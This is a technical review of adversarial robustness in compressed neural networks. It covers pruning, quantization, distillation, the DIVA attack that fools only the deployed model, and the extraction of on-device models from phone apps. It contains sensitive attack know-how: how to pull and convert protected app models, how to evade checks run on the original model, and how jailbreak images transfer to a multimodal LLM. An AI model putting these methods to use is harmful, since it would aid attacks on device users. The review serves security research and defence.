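A little pruning may improve a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that deleting unimportant weights leaves gradients that point along the features both networks share. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar effect in the language model Pythia-1.4B. On a spam-detection dataset, attack text computed on a moderately pruned copy sometimes transferred better than text computed on the full model.

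Su and colleagues' own attack uses the same idea. It deletes a different random set of parameters at every step, so the adversarial image can't depend too heavily on any of them. An attacker who has only the original model can do this without any training.

Zhao and colleagues also quantized the weights and activations of both networks. Transfer was stable above 8 bits and weaker at 4 bits. Their 4-bit format has one bit for the whole part of a number and three for the fraction, so its step is 1/8. Weights smaller than 1/16 in magnitude therefore round to zero, which means that quantizing to 4 bits also prunes the network.

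The paper attributes most of the weaker transfer to clipping of large values. But its 4-bit format has fewer integer bits and fewer fractional bits than its 8-bit format, so the experiment can't separate the effects of clipping from those of lost precision.

Two choices limit what can be concluded from the study about attackers. Zhao and colleagues fixed the settings of each attack instead of tuning them to each compressed network. They also chose attacks that they considered among the least transferable, to find a lower bound on transferability.

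That description fits DeepFool, whose images transferred only 7% of the time between separately trained copies of LeNet5 and 60% of the time between copies of CifarNet. It fits I-FGSM less well, because I-FGSM is similar to PGD, which transferred well between the copies of ResNet-18 that Ravikumar and colleagues retrained.

I-FGM's step multiplier was 10.0 on LeNet5 and 0.02 on CifarNet, because LeNet5 is very accurate and therefore has a small loss and small gradients. Any odd results from I-FGM on LeNet5 may reflect these small gradients more than the compression.

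### How much effect does an attack lose?

Zhao and colleagues published their results as curves. *AERIAL* (September 2026) gives exact figures for two small networks that decode brain recordings. Its measure, transfer efficiency, divides the accuracy that a transfer attack costs the target by the accuracy that a direct attack costs it:

$$E = \frac{a_0 - a_T}{a_0 - a_D}$$

Here $a_0$ is the target's accuracy without an attack, $a_T$ its accuracy under the transfer attack and $a_D$ its accuracy under the direct one. A value of 1 means that the transfer attack does as much damage as the direct one. With PGD at a budget of 0.005, the results were:

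| Network | Compression | Original to compressed | Compressed to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 50% of weights removed | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% of weights removed | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 0.979 | 0.996 |

Pruning weakened transfer more than rounding did in all four comparisons. Attacks transferred to or from the pruned networks did less damage than direct attacks for each of the nine people whose recordings the study used. The practical difference is small. The pruned EEGNet had 58.4% accuracy without an attack and 23.6% under a direct attack. Its transfer efficiency of 0.963 implies about 25% accuracy under an attack built on the original network.

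The gradients changed in the same order. On EEGNet, the cosine similarity between the original network's gradient and the compressed network's was 0.998 with 8-bit quantization, 0.990 with 30% of the weights removed and 0.921 with 50% removed. Retraining alone doesn't explain the difference, because an 8-bit version with quantization-aware training also scored 0.998.

EEGNet with 70% of its weights removed had an accuracy of 25.96% without an attack and 24.01% with one. The attack lowered accuracy by less than two points, but accuracy was already near chance, which is 25% for this four-class task.

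### Removing whole filters

In 2023, Vora and colleagues tested larger image classifiers. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and MobileNet, retraining as they pruned, and tested the pruned networks against attacks generated on unpruned ones. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 mostly changed by about one percentage point. They concluded that pruning leaves robustness roughly unchanged, but they didn't test attacks generated on the pruned networks themselves.

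Many of the attacks were too strong to reveal a difference. PGD had a budget of 0.3, which is about 77 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Under it, most of the networks scored below the 10% that guessing would give. Images made on a different architecture did nearly as well, as these results for VGG-19 show:

| Attack and surrogate | Unpruned VGG-19 | 50% of filters removed |
|---|---|---|
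| No attack | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| PGD, made on VGG-19 | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| PGD, made on ResNet-50 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| C&W, made on VGG-19 | 67.2% | 70.1% |
| C&W, made on ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 81.1% |

The weak C&W attack is more informative. Images made on ResNet-50 lowered VGG-19's accuracy by only 1.1 points, so this attack does depend on the surrogate. Images made on VGG-19 lowered the unpruned network's accuracy by 12.4 points and the pruned network's by 12.0, so removing half the filters left the network almost as vulnerable, at least in this test.

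In one exception, DenseNet-121 with 10% of its filters removed under one selection rule kept 18.6% accuracy under an automatic version of PGD, compared with 4.5% before pruning. With 20% removed, accuracy was 3.9%. This abrupt drop suggests that pruning itself did not cause the gain.

### Pruning that resists only the surrogate

Some pruning methods change a network enough to block many transfer attacks, but a direct attack still works. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, found an example using universal perturbations, which are single patterns that each make a network misclassify many images. An attacker can compute such a pattern once and reuse it on every device.

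The study compared two ways of pruning ResNet-18. Post-training pruning removed the least active 30% of one block in the finished network. Soft filter pruning removed 10% of the filters in each layer. Throughout training, this method repeatedly sets the weakest filters to zero and then lets them grow back.

On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10 brightness levels, patterns made on the networks pruned after training harmed the original as much as patterns made on the original did. Patterns made on the soft-pruned network did about half as much harm to the original. Patterns from every other model also harmed the soft-pruned network noticeably less than they harmed the other networks.

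Under direct attack, by contrast, no pruning method made the network significantly more robust to untargeted patterns. Patterns aimed at a particular class were less effective against the soft-pruned CIFAR-10 network for seven of the ten classes, but on a dataset of house numbers, soft pruning alone slightly reduced robustness to them.

The quantized CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks than to direct ones. They misclassified about 54% to 63% of images under direct attack, and 67% or more when the patterns came from the original network or from networks pruned after training. These rates include images that the networks misclassified even without an attack. Matachana and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking.

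It is unclear whether soft pruning itself blocked transfer. The soft-pruned CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.5% on unmodified images, compared with 94.0% for the original, a very large loss for removing 10% of the filters. The filters also changed throughout training, so the result may resemble a separately trained network more than a pruned copy. Testing the same attacks on a second unpruned ResNet-18, trained from different starting weights, would have shown how much of the resistance comes from separate training.

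The house-number results are more convincing because the soft-pruned network kept 96.8% accuracy and still resisted transferred patterns. Resistance was strongest when the developers also trained on blended or partly covered images, so the change in training data may matter as much as the pruning.

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, set out to block transfer deliberately. Their method gives each weight the score

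$$s(\theta_n) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \nabla_{\theta_n} L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a training image altered by PGD. It deletes the weights with the lowest scores, which are those where a small increase would most raise the loss on attacked images. The network then trains for another 40 passes through the data.

The experiments covered four architectures on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 and between 1/2 and 1/32 of the parameters kept. When the method chose weights across the whole network, accuracy under attacks computed on the unpruned original was never far below ordinary test accuracy. Under PGD computed on the pruned networks themselves, neither this method nor any conventional one kept accuracy high enough to count as a defence. Testing only with the original as a surrogate would therefore have made the networks pruned by this method look robust.

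Even the transfer result is probably too favourable, because O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made the transferred images from the training set, and they had also used attacked images from that set to choose what to prune. Testing with attacked images from the test set would show whether the resistance extends to attacks that the method has not already used.

The scoring rule may not be the main cause either. A positive gradient means that increasing a weight would raise the loss, but deleting a negative weight raises the weight's value to zero. The method can therefore delete weights whose removal makes the attack more effective. Random pruning also resisted transfer well at low compression, which suggests that disrupting important weights and retraining may be enough to produce the resistance.

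An attacker with the public original could disrupt and retrain it in the same way to build a better surrogate. But O'Brien Weiss and colleagues didn't measure how well attacks transfer between two networks pruned by their method.

### Pruning the image instead of the weights

In vision transformers, "pruning" can also mean removing tokens while keeping all the weights. These networks divide an image into patches, represent each patch as a token, and can save computation by dropping the tokens that seem least useful.

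*Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (Parekh, Shukla and Shah, 2022) tested universal perturbations on token-dropping vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with keep rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Perturbations made on the full network still transferred very well, but less so to networks that dropped more tokens. The token-dropping networks were also more vulnerable than the full network.

In *Pruned but Not Protected*, a blog post about this research, Parekh describes the pruning as the removal of small weights and attributes the vulnerability to the loss of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another. The paper's experiments don't support that explanation, because they dropped tokens and didn't compare attention heads.

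*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, with images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Two ways of dropping tokens each stopped the attack from transferring, reducing its success to zero on two sets of requests.

Parekh and colleagues' attacker had the full version of the target, whereas these images came from an attack built to transfer between models. That attack may have succeeded by only a small margin. The paper also tests an attacker who knows the complete rule for dropping tokens and accounts for it when adjusting the image. That test is a better guide to how long such protection would last.

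### Does a student share its teacher's weaknesses?

The teacher is the natural surrogate for a distilled model. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities, so an attacker who can download the teacher has a network whose outputs are much like the student's.

However, two models can give similar answers but have different gradients. For example, the functions $x$ and $x - \sin(2\pi x)$ are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about −5.3. A student that matches its teacher perfectly on the training images could still respond differently to small changes to those images.

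Distilled models (students) can inherit their teacher's mistakes. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a teacher learned to write "tha" instead of "the" in Shakespeare's text. Its students learned the same error, and learned it more strongly when training gave more weight to the teacher's outputs. This is weaker evidence about inputs designed to fool a network, because the error appears on ordinary text, where the student directly copies the teacher.

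*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) measures shared weaknesses more directly, in students that learn robustness from a robust teacher. It measures the share of adversarial examples made on the student that also fool the teacher. This share varied between students, and those with a higher share tended to be more robust. A student therefore does not necessarily share its teacher's weaknesses, even when it is trained to behave like the teacher under attack.

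Attackers can also use distillation, by training a student on the outputs of a hidden teacher model and attacking the student. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) proves that, under several assumptions, this eventually produces an adversarial example that also fools the teacher. One assumption is that the student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities closely on every training point.

Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, distilled ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 into one ResNet-18 and used it to attack a third network, GoogLeNet, on CIFAR-10. PGD images made on the student succeeded 95% of the time and took 33 seconds to make, compared with 96% and 200 seconds for images made on both teachers together. The images differed from the originals by about 25 brightness levels on average (root mean square), a large change that makes attacks from any surrogate more likely to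 succeed.

Both papers use the student as the surrogate. Transferring an attack to a deployed student is the opposite direction, and Parekh and colleagues come closest to testing it. They report that attacks transferred very well from the original vision transformer to two distilled versions, in all three sizes they tried.

Only one of the two distilled versions was smaller than the original. At the smallest model size, the other took up 23 megabytes, compared with 22 for the original. The paper describes that version's method as learning from a convolutional network, yet attributes the attack's transfer to the version's dependence on the original transformer. If the teacher was a convolutional network, the attack transferred between two transformers with similar training, rather than from teacher to student. The smaller version shares weights between layers and learns from a larger transformer,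 so it is better evidence of how attacks carry over to compressed models.

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, compared pruned, distilled and quantized networks using product photographs of office objects. They made separate adversarial images for each network, so this was a test of direct attacks. These are the accuracies under their heavier attacks:

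| Network | No attack | PGD | C&W | Random black and white pixels | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the original and teacher | 90.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, pruned to 11.2 million parameters | 87.9% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 40.6% | 16.8% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-50, same size | 90.4% | 58.7% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18, trained without a teacher | 89.3% | 1.8% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 22.3% |
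| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 87.2% | – | 87.9% | 58.0% | – |

The 8-bit network scored slightly higher under C&W than without an attack, so the attack failed. Shen and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. They treat the distilled network's 65.9% as real robustness and recommend distillation over pruning.

That figure is also suspect. The student's lead over its teacher was 58.7 points under PGD but only 6.8 points under random black and white pixels, an attack that doesn't use gradients. Masked gradients would produce this pattern, although the pixel attack may simply be weak.

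Differences in training complicate the comparison with pruning. Shen and colleagues retrained the pruned ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 with a starting learning rate ten times that of the pruned ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. At 11.2 million parameters, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 averaged 49.1% and 39.6% under heavy attack, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 averaged 16.8% and 9.3%. The students were trained with settings different from those of either pair, so some of their advantage may come from those settings and not from the teacher.

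Running the teacher's adversarial images on the student would help show whether the student's robustness is real. If the student classified fewer than 58.7% of the PGD images correctly, the direct attack had missed images that fool the student and so overstated its robustness. If the student did better than that, the teacher would be the weaker surrogate, but both tests might still have missed gradient masking in the student.

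## What can an attacker do who holds both models?

An attacker who has both the original and the deployed model can look for inputs on which the two give different answers. Such inputs exist even without an attack, because compression changes some of a network's answers on ordinary data.

### How often do the two models disagree?

In 2022, Hao and colleagues counted these changes for three ImageNet classifiers, which they had quantized to 8 bits with two passes of quantization-aware training:

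| Network | Original accuracy | 8-bit accuracy | Images only the original got right | Images only the 8-bit version got right | Both kinds, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

The drop in accuracy hides most of the changed predictions because newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones. The compressed ResNet-50 misclassified 1,510 images that the original got right and correctly classified 925 that the original got wrong, a net loss of 585, or 2% of about 30,000 images. The last column still undercounts the disagreements because it leaves out images that both versions get wrong in different ways. More passes of quantization-aware training didn't improve accuracy and made the two versions disagree more.

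Language models show the same cancellation. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline on a benchmark task. The share of test items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

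How often answers change depends on how far compression moves the model's probabilities. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. It measures the difference at each position by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the original and the altered copy give each possible next token. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. If compression moves 3% of the probability from some tokens to others on average, the model's top choice typically changes at about 3% of positions.

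Compression changes a model's top choice when it closes the gap between the two leading scores. Felicio found that compression narrowed small gaps about as often as it widened them. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* that image and text classifiers tend to disagree with their quantized versions when the top two classes have similar scores. Artificially distorting the input raised the share of disagreements by up to 5.28 percentage points.

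Compression therefore acts a bit like a random push, mostly changing the answers for images that were already near a class boundary. An attacker with both models doesn't have to wait for such an image and can move one to where the two models' boundaries differ.

### Fooling only the deployed model

Hao and colleagues call their method DIVA, for differential evasive attack. It looks for a change within the perturbation budget that keeps the original right and makes the deployed model wrong:

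$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ p_O(y \mid x') - c\, p_D(y \mid x')$$

Here $p_O$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the original and the deployed model give to the correct label $y$. The constant $c$ is the weight on fooling the deployed model relative to keeping the original correct. The attacker runs PGD on this objective, so each step follows the original's gradient minus $c$ times the deployed model's.

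For example, suppose brightening pixel A lowers the correct label's probability by 3 points in the original model and 2 in the deployed model, while brightening pixel B lowers it by 1 point in the original and 4 in the deployed model. Ordinary PGD on the deployed model brightens both pixels, which lowers the probability by 6 points in the deployed model and 4 in the original. With $c = 1$, DIVA brightens B but darkens A, so the probability falls by only 2 points in the deployed model but rises by 2 in the original. With $c = 2$, DIVA would brighten both pixels, as PGD does.

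Hao and colleagues tested the attack with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. They counted a success only if the deployed model misclassified the altered image and the original still got it right. The baseline was ordinary PGD computed on the deployed model. The ranges cover the three quantized networks:

| Attack | Models the attacker has | Images that fool only the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | deployed | 30.2–50.9% |
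| DIVA, white-box | original and deployed | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA, semi-black-box | deployed | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA, black-box | neither | 30.3–77.2% |

PGD's figures are low because many of the images that fooled the deployed model also fooled the original. PGD fooled the 8-bit ResNet-50 on 98.7% of images, but only about 41% fooled that version alone, so roughly 58% must have fooled both. DIVA fooled the 8-bit version on 97.0% of images, and the original still classified nearly all of them correctly. Keeping the original's predictions correct lowered DIVA's success rate against the deployed model by 1.7 to 3.6 points across the three networks.

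These disagreements are also large. On unaltered images, the two versions' probabilities for the correct class differed by 7.9 points on average. The gap was 18.6 to 25 points under PGD and 56.6 to 72.4 points under DIVA.

The result also held for a real integer model. Hao and colleagues quantized a face-recognition network that identifies 150 people, which reduced its accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.0%. TensorFlow Lite doesn't provide gradients, so they computed the attack on the fake-quantized training version and tested the images on the converted 8-bit model, where the attack succeeded 98% of the time. In one case the 8-bit model misidentified an actor with 95.7% confidence, while the original identified him correctly with 93.4% confidence.

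This is good evidence that attacks using straight-through gradients from a fake-quantized copy work on models that run in integer arithmetic, which Costa and Pinto doubted for their microcontroller models. According to the code Hao and colleagues released, though, the "edge" machine was an ARM server with 62 GiB of memory, not a phone, and it received the altered faces as data files rather than through a camera.

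DIVA also worked on pruned networks, with success rates of at least 97.8%. PGD came much closer to DIVA on these networks than on the quantized ones, probably because the pruned networks differed more from their originals. The pruned networks disagreed with their originals on 17.1% to 33.5% of ordinary images, so an attack designed only to fool the pruned network often failed to fool the original.

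### Rebuilding the missing model

For the semi-black-box attack, Hao and colleagues built a surrogate for the original model by distilling the quantized model. They then ran DIVA on the surrogate and the deployed model, and tested the resulting images on the real original. The success rate was still above 71% on every network, though the shared public starting weights probably helped.

The black-box attack, which needs surrogates for both models, is much harder. DIVA relies on the difference between two similar networks, and each surrogate adds errors that may be as large as that difference. On a stricter measure, which also requires that the deployed model's wrong answer isn't among the original's top five, black-box success was 17.6% to 21%. PGD did better, but it had access to the deployed model itself. White-box DIVA's success rate on the same measure was 2.6 to 4.2 times PGD's.

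### What adversarial training changes

Hao and colleagues also attacked a quantized ResNet-50 whose original had undergone adversarial training. With $c = 5$, DIVA fooled the deployed model but not the original on 12.8% of images, compared with 10.5% for PGD. DIVA's rate was down steeply from more than 90%. They report that $c = 1.5$ worked best, with a success rate 10.1% above PGD's. If they mean percentage points, as they must for this setting to beat $c = 5$, the rate was about 20.6%.

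Despite the fall, users of the deployed model were still exposed after adversarial training. The model's accuracy was 22.63% under PGD and 21.77% under DIVA with $c = 5$, so it misclassified more than three-quarters of the attacked images. Most successful attacks on it now fooled the original as well, which made them easier for an operator to notice. Hao and colleagues suggest that training both models against worst-case changes leaves less space between their class boundaries.

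### What a check on the original can miss

The original models correctly classified at least 92% of the images that white-box DIVA generated, while the quantized models correctly classified at most 5%. A tester who ran those images only through the original models would see few errors.

The same problem affects worst-case accuracy. An image counts as safe for the original model if no change within the budget fools it, but one of those changes may still fool the deployed model. A robustness figure for the original therefore does not guarantee any minimum robustness for the deployed model.

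DIVA's headline results don't show how large that error is in practice. The undefended originals weren't robust. PGD images fooled both versions of ResNet-50 about 58% of the time, so the original's worst-case accuracy on those photographs was at most about 42%, and a tester is unlikely to have certified it. The adversarially trained pair is more relevant, because a developer might well report that original's robustness. But even the images that fooled only the quantized version of that pair don't show that the original is robust on those photographs, since a different change to the same photograph may fool it.

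Replaying suspicious inputs through the original model has a similar weakness. If an operator does this with a misidentified face, the original identifies it correctly, and the operator may blame the camera or the device. PGD images would also have fooled the original ResNet-50 more than half the time, which would have pointed to an attack.

Running every input through both models and flagging disagreements would catch DIVA images, but with many false alarms. If ten of 10,000 photographs were attacks, an operator using ResNet-50 would have to look through about 800 ordinary disagreements. Flagging only large gaps in confidence should help, because ordinary disagreements tend to have small gaps. An attacker who expected this could stop altering the image as soon as the deployed model's answer changed, when the gap is smaller.

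All this assumes that operators rely on the original. Hao and colleagues argue that they do, because a company may have thousands of compressed versions for different devices. They cite Facebook's estimate that its models run on more than 2,000 kinds of chip. However, *DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) says that practitioners often run as much labelled test data as they can through the quantized network to measure its loss of accuracy. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applies a similar two-model objective to language models, says that developers often evaluate models at a higher precision than they deploy.

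Both practices may be common. Even a routine accuracy test on the quantized network wouldn't reveal the attack, because the test uses ordinary inputs. The premise matters most after an incident. If an operator replays the image on the exact version of the model that failed, they will see the failure at once, and DIVA loses most of its advantage over PGD.

The success rates also depend on how Hao and colleagues chose their 3,000 test images, which every model in the comparison classified correctly. Both versions of ResNet-50 were right on about 67% of ordinary photographs. If DIVA worked equally well on all of those, it would fool the deployed model but not the original on about 65% of all photographs, and another 5% would need no attack. Hao and colleagues used only one perturbation budget, so their results don't show how small a change can make the models disagree.

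Yu and colleagues tested Spear, which is also designed to leave the original model's answers unchanged, with several budgets and with formats that included 4-bit weights and 8-bit floating point. They report that Spear had only a trivial effect on the original image classifiers. For object detectors, they give results only for the compressed versions, so there is less support for the claim that Spear leaves the original detectors' answers unchanged.

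### Searching without gradients

Software testers try to find the same disagreements before release. Their methods usually need only the two models' outputs, so an attacker who can query both could also use them.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, start from an image on which the models agree and alter it repeatedly with noise, blur or random pixel changes. They keep an altered image $x$ if it scores at least as high as the best one so far on

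$$H(x) = 1000\,\lvert p_f(x) - p_g(x) \rvert + O(x)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the two models' highest class probabilities. $O(x)$ is 1 if the pair of outputs is unlike any seen before and 0 otherwise. A widening gap in confidence counts most, and novelty decides between images whose gaps differ by less than 0.001. The search also favours the kinds of alteration that have raised the score most often.

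This search found a disagreement from every starting image, after about 25 queries on average, on 21 pairs of original and compressed classifiers. The compressed models included quantized, pruned and distilled ones. An earlier tool, DiffChaser, needed more than 3,600 queries and succeeded on 12% to 21% of ImageNet images.

Ordinary adversarial images were far less effective at making the two models disagree. When Tian and colleagues made them for three compressed digit classifiers, the compressed model and its original disagreed on an average of only 18.6 in 10,000. The models disagreed on 30% to 51% of Hao and colleagues' PGD images, but these were ImageNet networks that already disagreed on 6% to 8% of ordinary photographs. Two of Tian and colleagues' 8-bit digit classifiers disagreed with their originals on fewer than 10 of 10,000 test images, so an attack had much less existing disagreement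 to exploit.

The search's perfect success rate isn't comparable with DIVA's because Tian and colleagues set no limit on the total change to an image and count any disagreement between the models, even if the original model is wrong. Their result shows that disagreements are easy to reach, but it doesn't show that an attacker can reach them with changes too small to notice.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use by searching over distortions that might occur naturally in aerial images with 100 or more colour bands. They discarded images that fell below a set quality. For three of their eight pairs of original and 8-bit models, the ordinary test data contained no disagreements, but random distortions produced at least 110 disagreements for every pair. On one network, a guided search raised the typical share of generated images that caused a disagreement from 1.07%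 to 24.05%. The original networks were at least 99.79% accurate, so even a nearly perfect test score is a poor guide to how the two versions differ on slightly degraded images.

Developers can remove some of the disagreements that such searches find. Hu and colleagues compared four training methods and found that quantization-aware training reduced disagreements the most. Retraining the original model on the disagreements didn't lower the total, because new ones appeared elsewhere. Tian and colleagues trained a small extra network to correct the compressed model's output probabilities without changing the model itself. This repaired up to 48% of the disagreements and made their search less effective against the repaired models. However, an attacker who obtained the extra network could include it in the next search.

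## Which attacker is realistic for phones and embedded devices?

A phone or camera that runs a neural network has to store it, so anyone who owns the device can try to copy the network. To harm someone else, the attacker must also get an altered input into that person's device. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, consider copying the network often practical, because attackers can work on their own phones. They consider getting the input into another person's phone much harder, because users normally control what their phones process.

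### Unpacking an app

An attacker can extract a model from an Android app by unpacking the app with Apktool, a free tool, and searching for files ending in .tflite, the format of Google's TensorFlow Lite. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, did this with 62,822 apps from Google Play and found 267 working models in 101 of them. Of these models, 182 were duplicates from Google's Mobile Vision framework, so an attack on one of those could work in many apps.

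Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, searched 173,905 apps from 2021 and 2022. TensorFlow packages appeared in 674 of them, and 244 yielded a model.

Few apps in either search contained a TensorFlow Lite model, so the share of machine-learning apps that protect their models is more informative. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that 41% didn't protect them. When an app did protect its model, the researchers waited for the app to decrypt it, then copied it from memory. This worked on 18 of the 29 apps whose machine-learning features they could trigger, or 62%, though the paper prints 66%. If the 62% rate held for all protected apps, an attacker could copy a model from about 78% of machine-learning apps, including the unprotected ones.

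These Android counts are several years old, but newer evidence comes from Apple's own software. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles, more than half from firmware anyone can download. It classed 368, or 32%, as having readable weights. The scan for separate weight files looked for raw 32-bit numbers and could miss other formats, so the other two-thirds weren't necessarily encrypted. The researchers found no encryption they recognized in any of the weight formats.

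Quantization doesn't hide weights either. Agyemang and colleagues recovered the layer layout and quantization scheme of an 8-bit network that detects Siri's wake word, one version of which had 42 scale factors. They also converted 155 compiled models into a form that ordinary software can run, which lets an attacker query them privately and without limit.

### Getting gradients from a phone model

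A TensorFlow Lite file supports inference but not gradient computation, so an attacker who has extracted one can't run PGD on it directly. Zhou and colleagues built REOM, a tool that converts the file to ONNX, a common exchange format, and then to PyTorch, which can compute gradients. Existing converters worked for only 16 of the 244 models.

REOM fixes three main problems:

1. It converts integer weights back to floating point using the scales and zero-points stored in the file.
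2. It replaces operations that exist only in phone software with combinations of ordinary ones.
3. For an unknown operation, it tries the supported operation with the most similar name and keeps it if the outputs are close enough on 100 random inputs.

REOM converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations.

The second fix also makes the network smooth. Where the phone would quantize an activation $x$ with scale $s$ and zero-point $z$, REOM computes

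$$y = \text{clip}\left(x/s + z,\ 0,\ 255\right)$$

and leaves out the rounding. With a scale of 0.1 and a zero-point of 0, an activation of 0.42 becomes 4.2, while the phone would store 4. Zhou and colleagues call their attack white-box, but for a network with rounded activations it is a transfer attack from a very close surrogate. On nine models that they tested for accuracy, the converted version was within 1.4 percentage points of the phone version.

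They then attacked these nine models, which came from Huang, Hu and Chen's collection and from TensorFlow Hub, Google's library of public models. For comparison, they took a similar public model for each one, fine-tuned it on suitable data, and used it as the surrogate. These are the PGD success rates among images that the phone model had classified correctly:

| Task | Converted model, budget 0.01 | Converted model, budget 1.0 | Fine-tuned surrogate, budget 1.0 |
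|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 89.03% | 99.65% | 10.23% |
| Plants | 72.31% | 99.92% | 41.40% |
| Cassava disease | 57.97% | 99.87% | 30.86% |
| Birds | 56.00% | 99.49% | 27.72% |
| Insects | 41.82% | 96.27% | 23.89% |
| Fruit | 2.90% | 99.55% | 4.02% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 100.00% | 3.02% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% | 100.00% | 1.96% |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 100.00% | 12.42% |

On the ImageNet model, attack success rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with a perturbation a hundred times smaller. This is the paper's headline result and the best among its nine models. At the same small perturbation size, success stayed below 3% on four of the others.

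The small-budget results may not apply to ordinary photographs. The budget limits the Euclidean size of the whole change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a value has to move by about 0.002 to round to a different brightness level, and a budget of 0.01 allows at most 26 values in the image to move that far. Saving the image as an ordinary photograph would therefore erase almost all of the attack. Either the models received unrounded numbers or the paper measures distance on another scale.

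The comparison is fairer when both attackers have the larger budget. Attacks using the converted models then succeed at least 96% of the time on every task, while those using the surrogates succeed at most 41% of the time. This is strong evidence that an attacker with the app's own file does much better than one with a related public model.

Zhou and colleagues' work doesn't show that the developer's uncompressed model would be a poor surrogate, because they never had the original uncompressed models. Yang and colleagues' attacks on a 32-bit ResNet-18 almost always fooled the 8-bit version of the same model.

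### Using the model's public ancestor

Many developers fine-tune a public network for their own task and then compress it. The public network differs from the uncompressed version of the deployed model because fine-tuning changes some of the weights.

Huang, Hu and Chen looked for ancestors by comparing models layer by layer. They scored structural similarity as

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 L_{\text{match}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

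where $L_{\text{match}}$ is the length of the longest sequence of layers that the two models share, in order, and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number of layers in both models together. After they set aside the 182 duplicates, 43 of the remaining 85 models were more than 80% similar to a model on TensorFlow Hub. That is 50.59%, though the paper's conclusion gives 61.18%.

They attacked ten of these models with 11 methods and ten images per model. Attacks computed on the ancestor succeeded 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for attacks computed on a randomly chosen public model. Attacks worked better when a model's weights were closer to its ancestor's. A fruit classifier that shared 30% of its ancestor's parameters misclassified 4% of the attacked images, and a skin-cancer classifier that shared 98% misclassified 57%.

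Some of those successes were probably not caused by the attack. Ten of the 11 attacks from the random model fooled the skin-cancer classifier on exactly three images out of ten, which suggests that the classifier gets those three wrong even without an attack. If the same is true of the other models, the ancestor's contribution is closer to 16 points than 23.

A year later, Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, improved the surrogate by fine-tuning the ancestor model to separate the class under attack from everything else, imitating the app developer's fine-tuning. They report success against 38 of 53 apps and more than double the earlier attack's success rate.

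In both studies, the researchers had to extract the app's model to identify its ancestor. They used the ancestor because they couldn't get gradients from the extracted file. Now that tools such as REOM exist, an attacker in that position would usually do better to convert the file itself.

An ancestor or another version of the target model is more useful to an attacker when the target is hard to read. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack on iPhone apps in which the companion Android apps served as surrogates. They also describe ArrowMatch, which recovers disguised weights by comparing their directions with those of public pre-trained weights.

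### Reading a protected device

Encrypting a model on disk makes it harder to find, but the phone has to decrypt it before running it. Secure hardware can keep some or all of the computation out of ordinary memory. Huang, Zheng and colleagues warn that extraction is not always easy, because some developers use their own encryption and their own software for running models.

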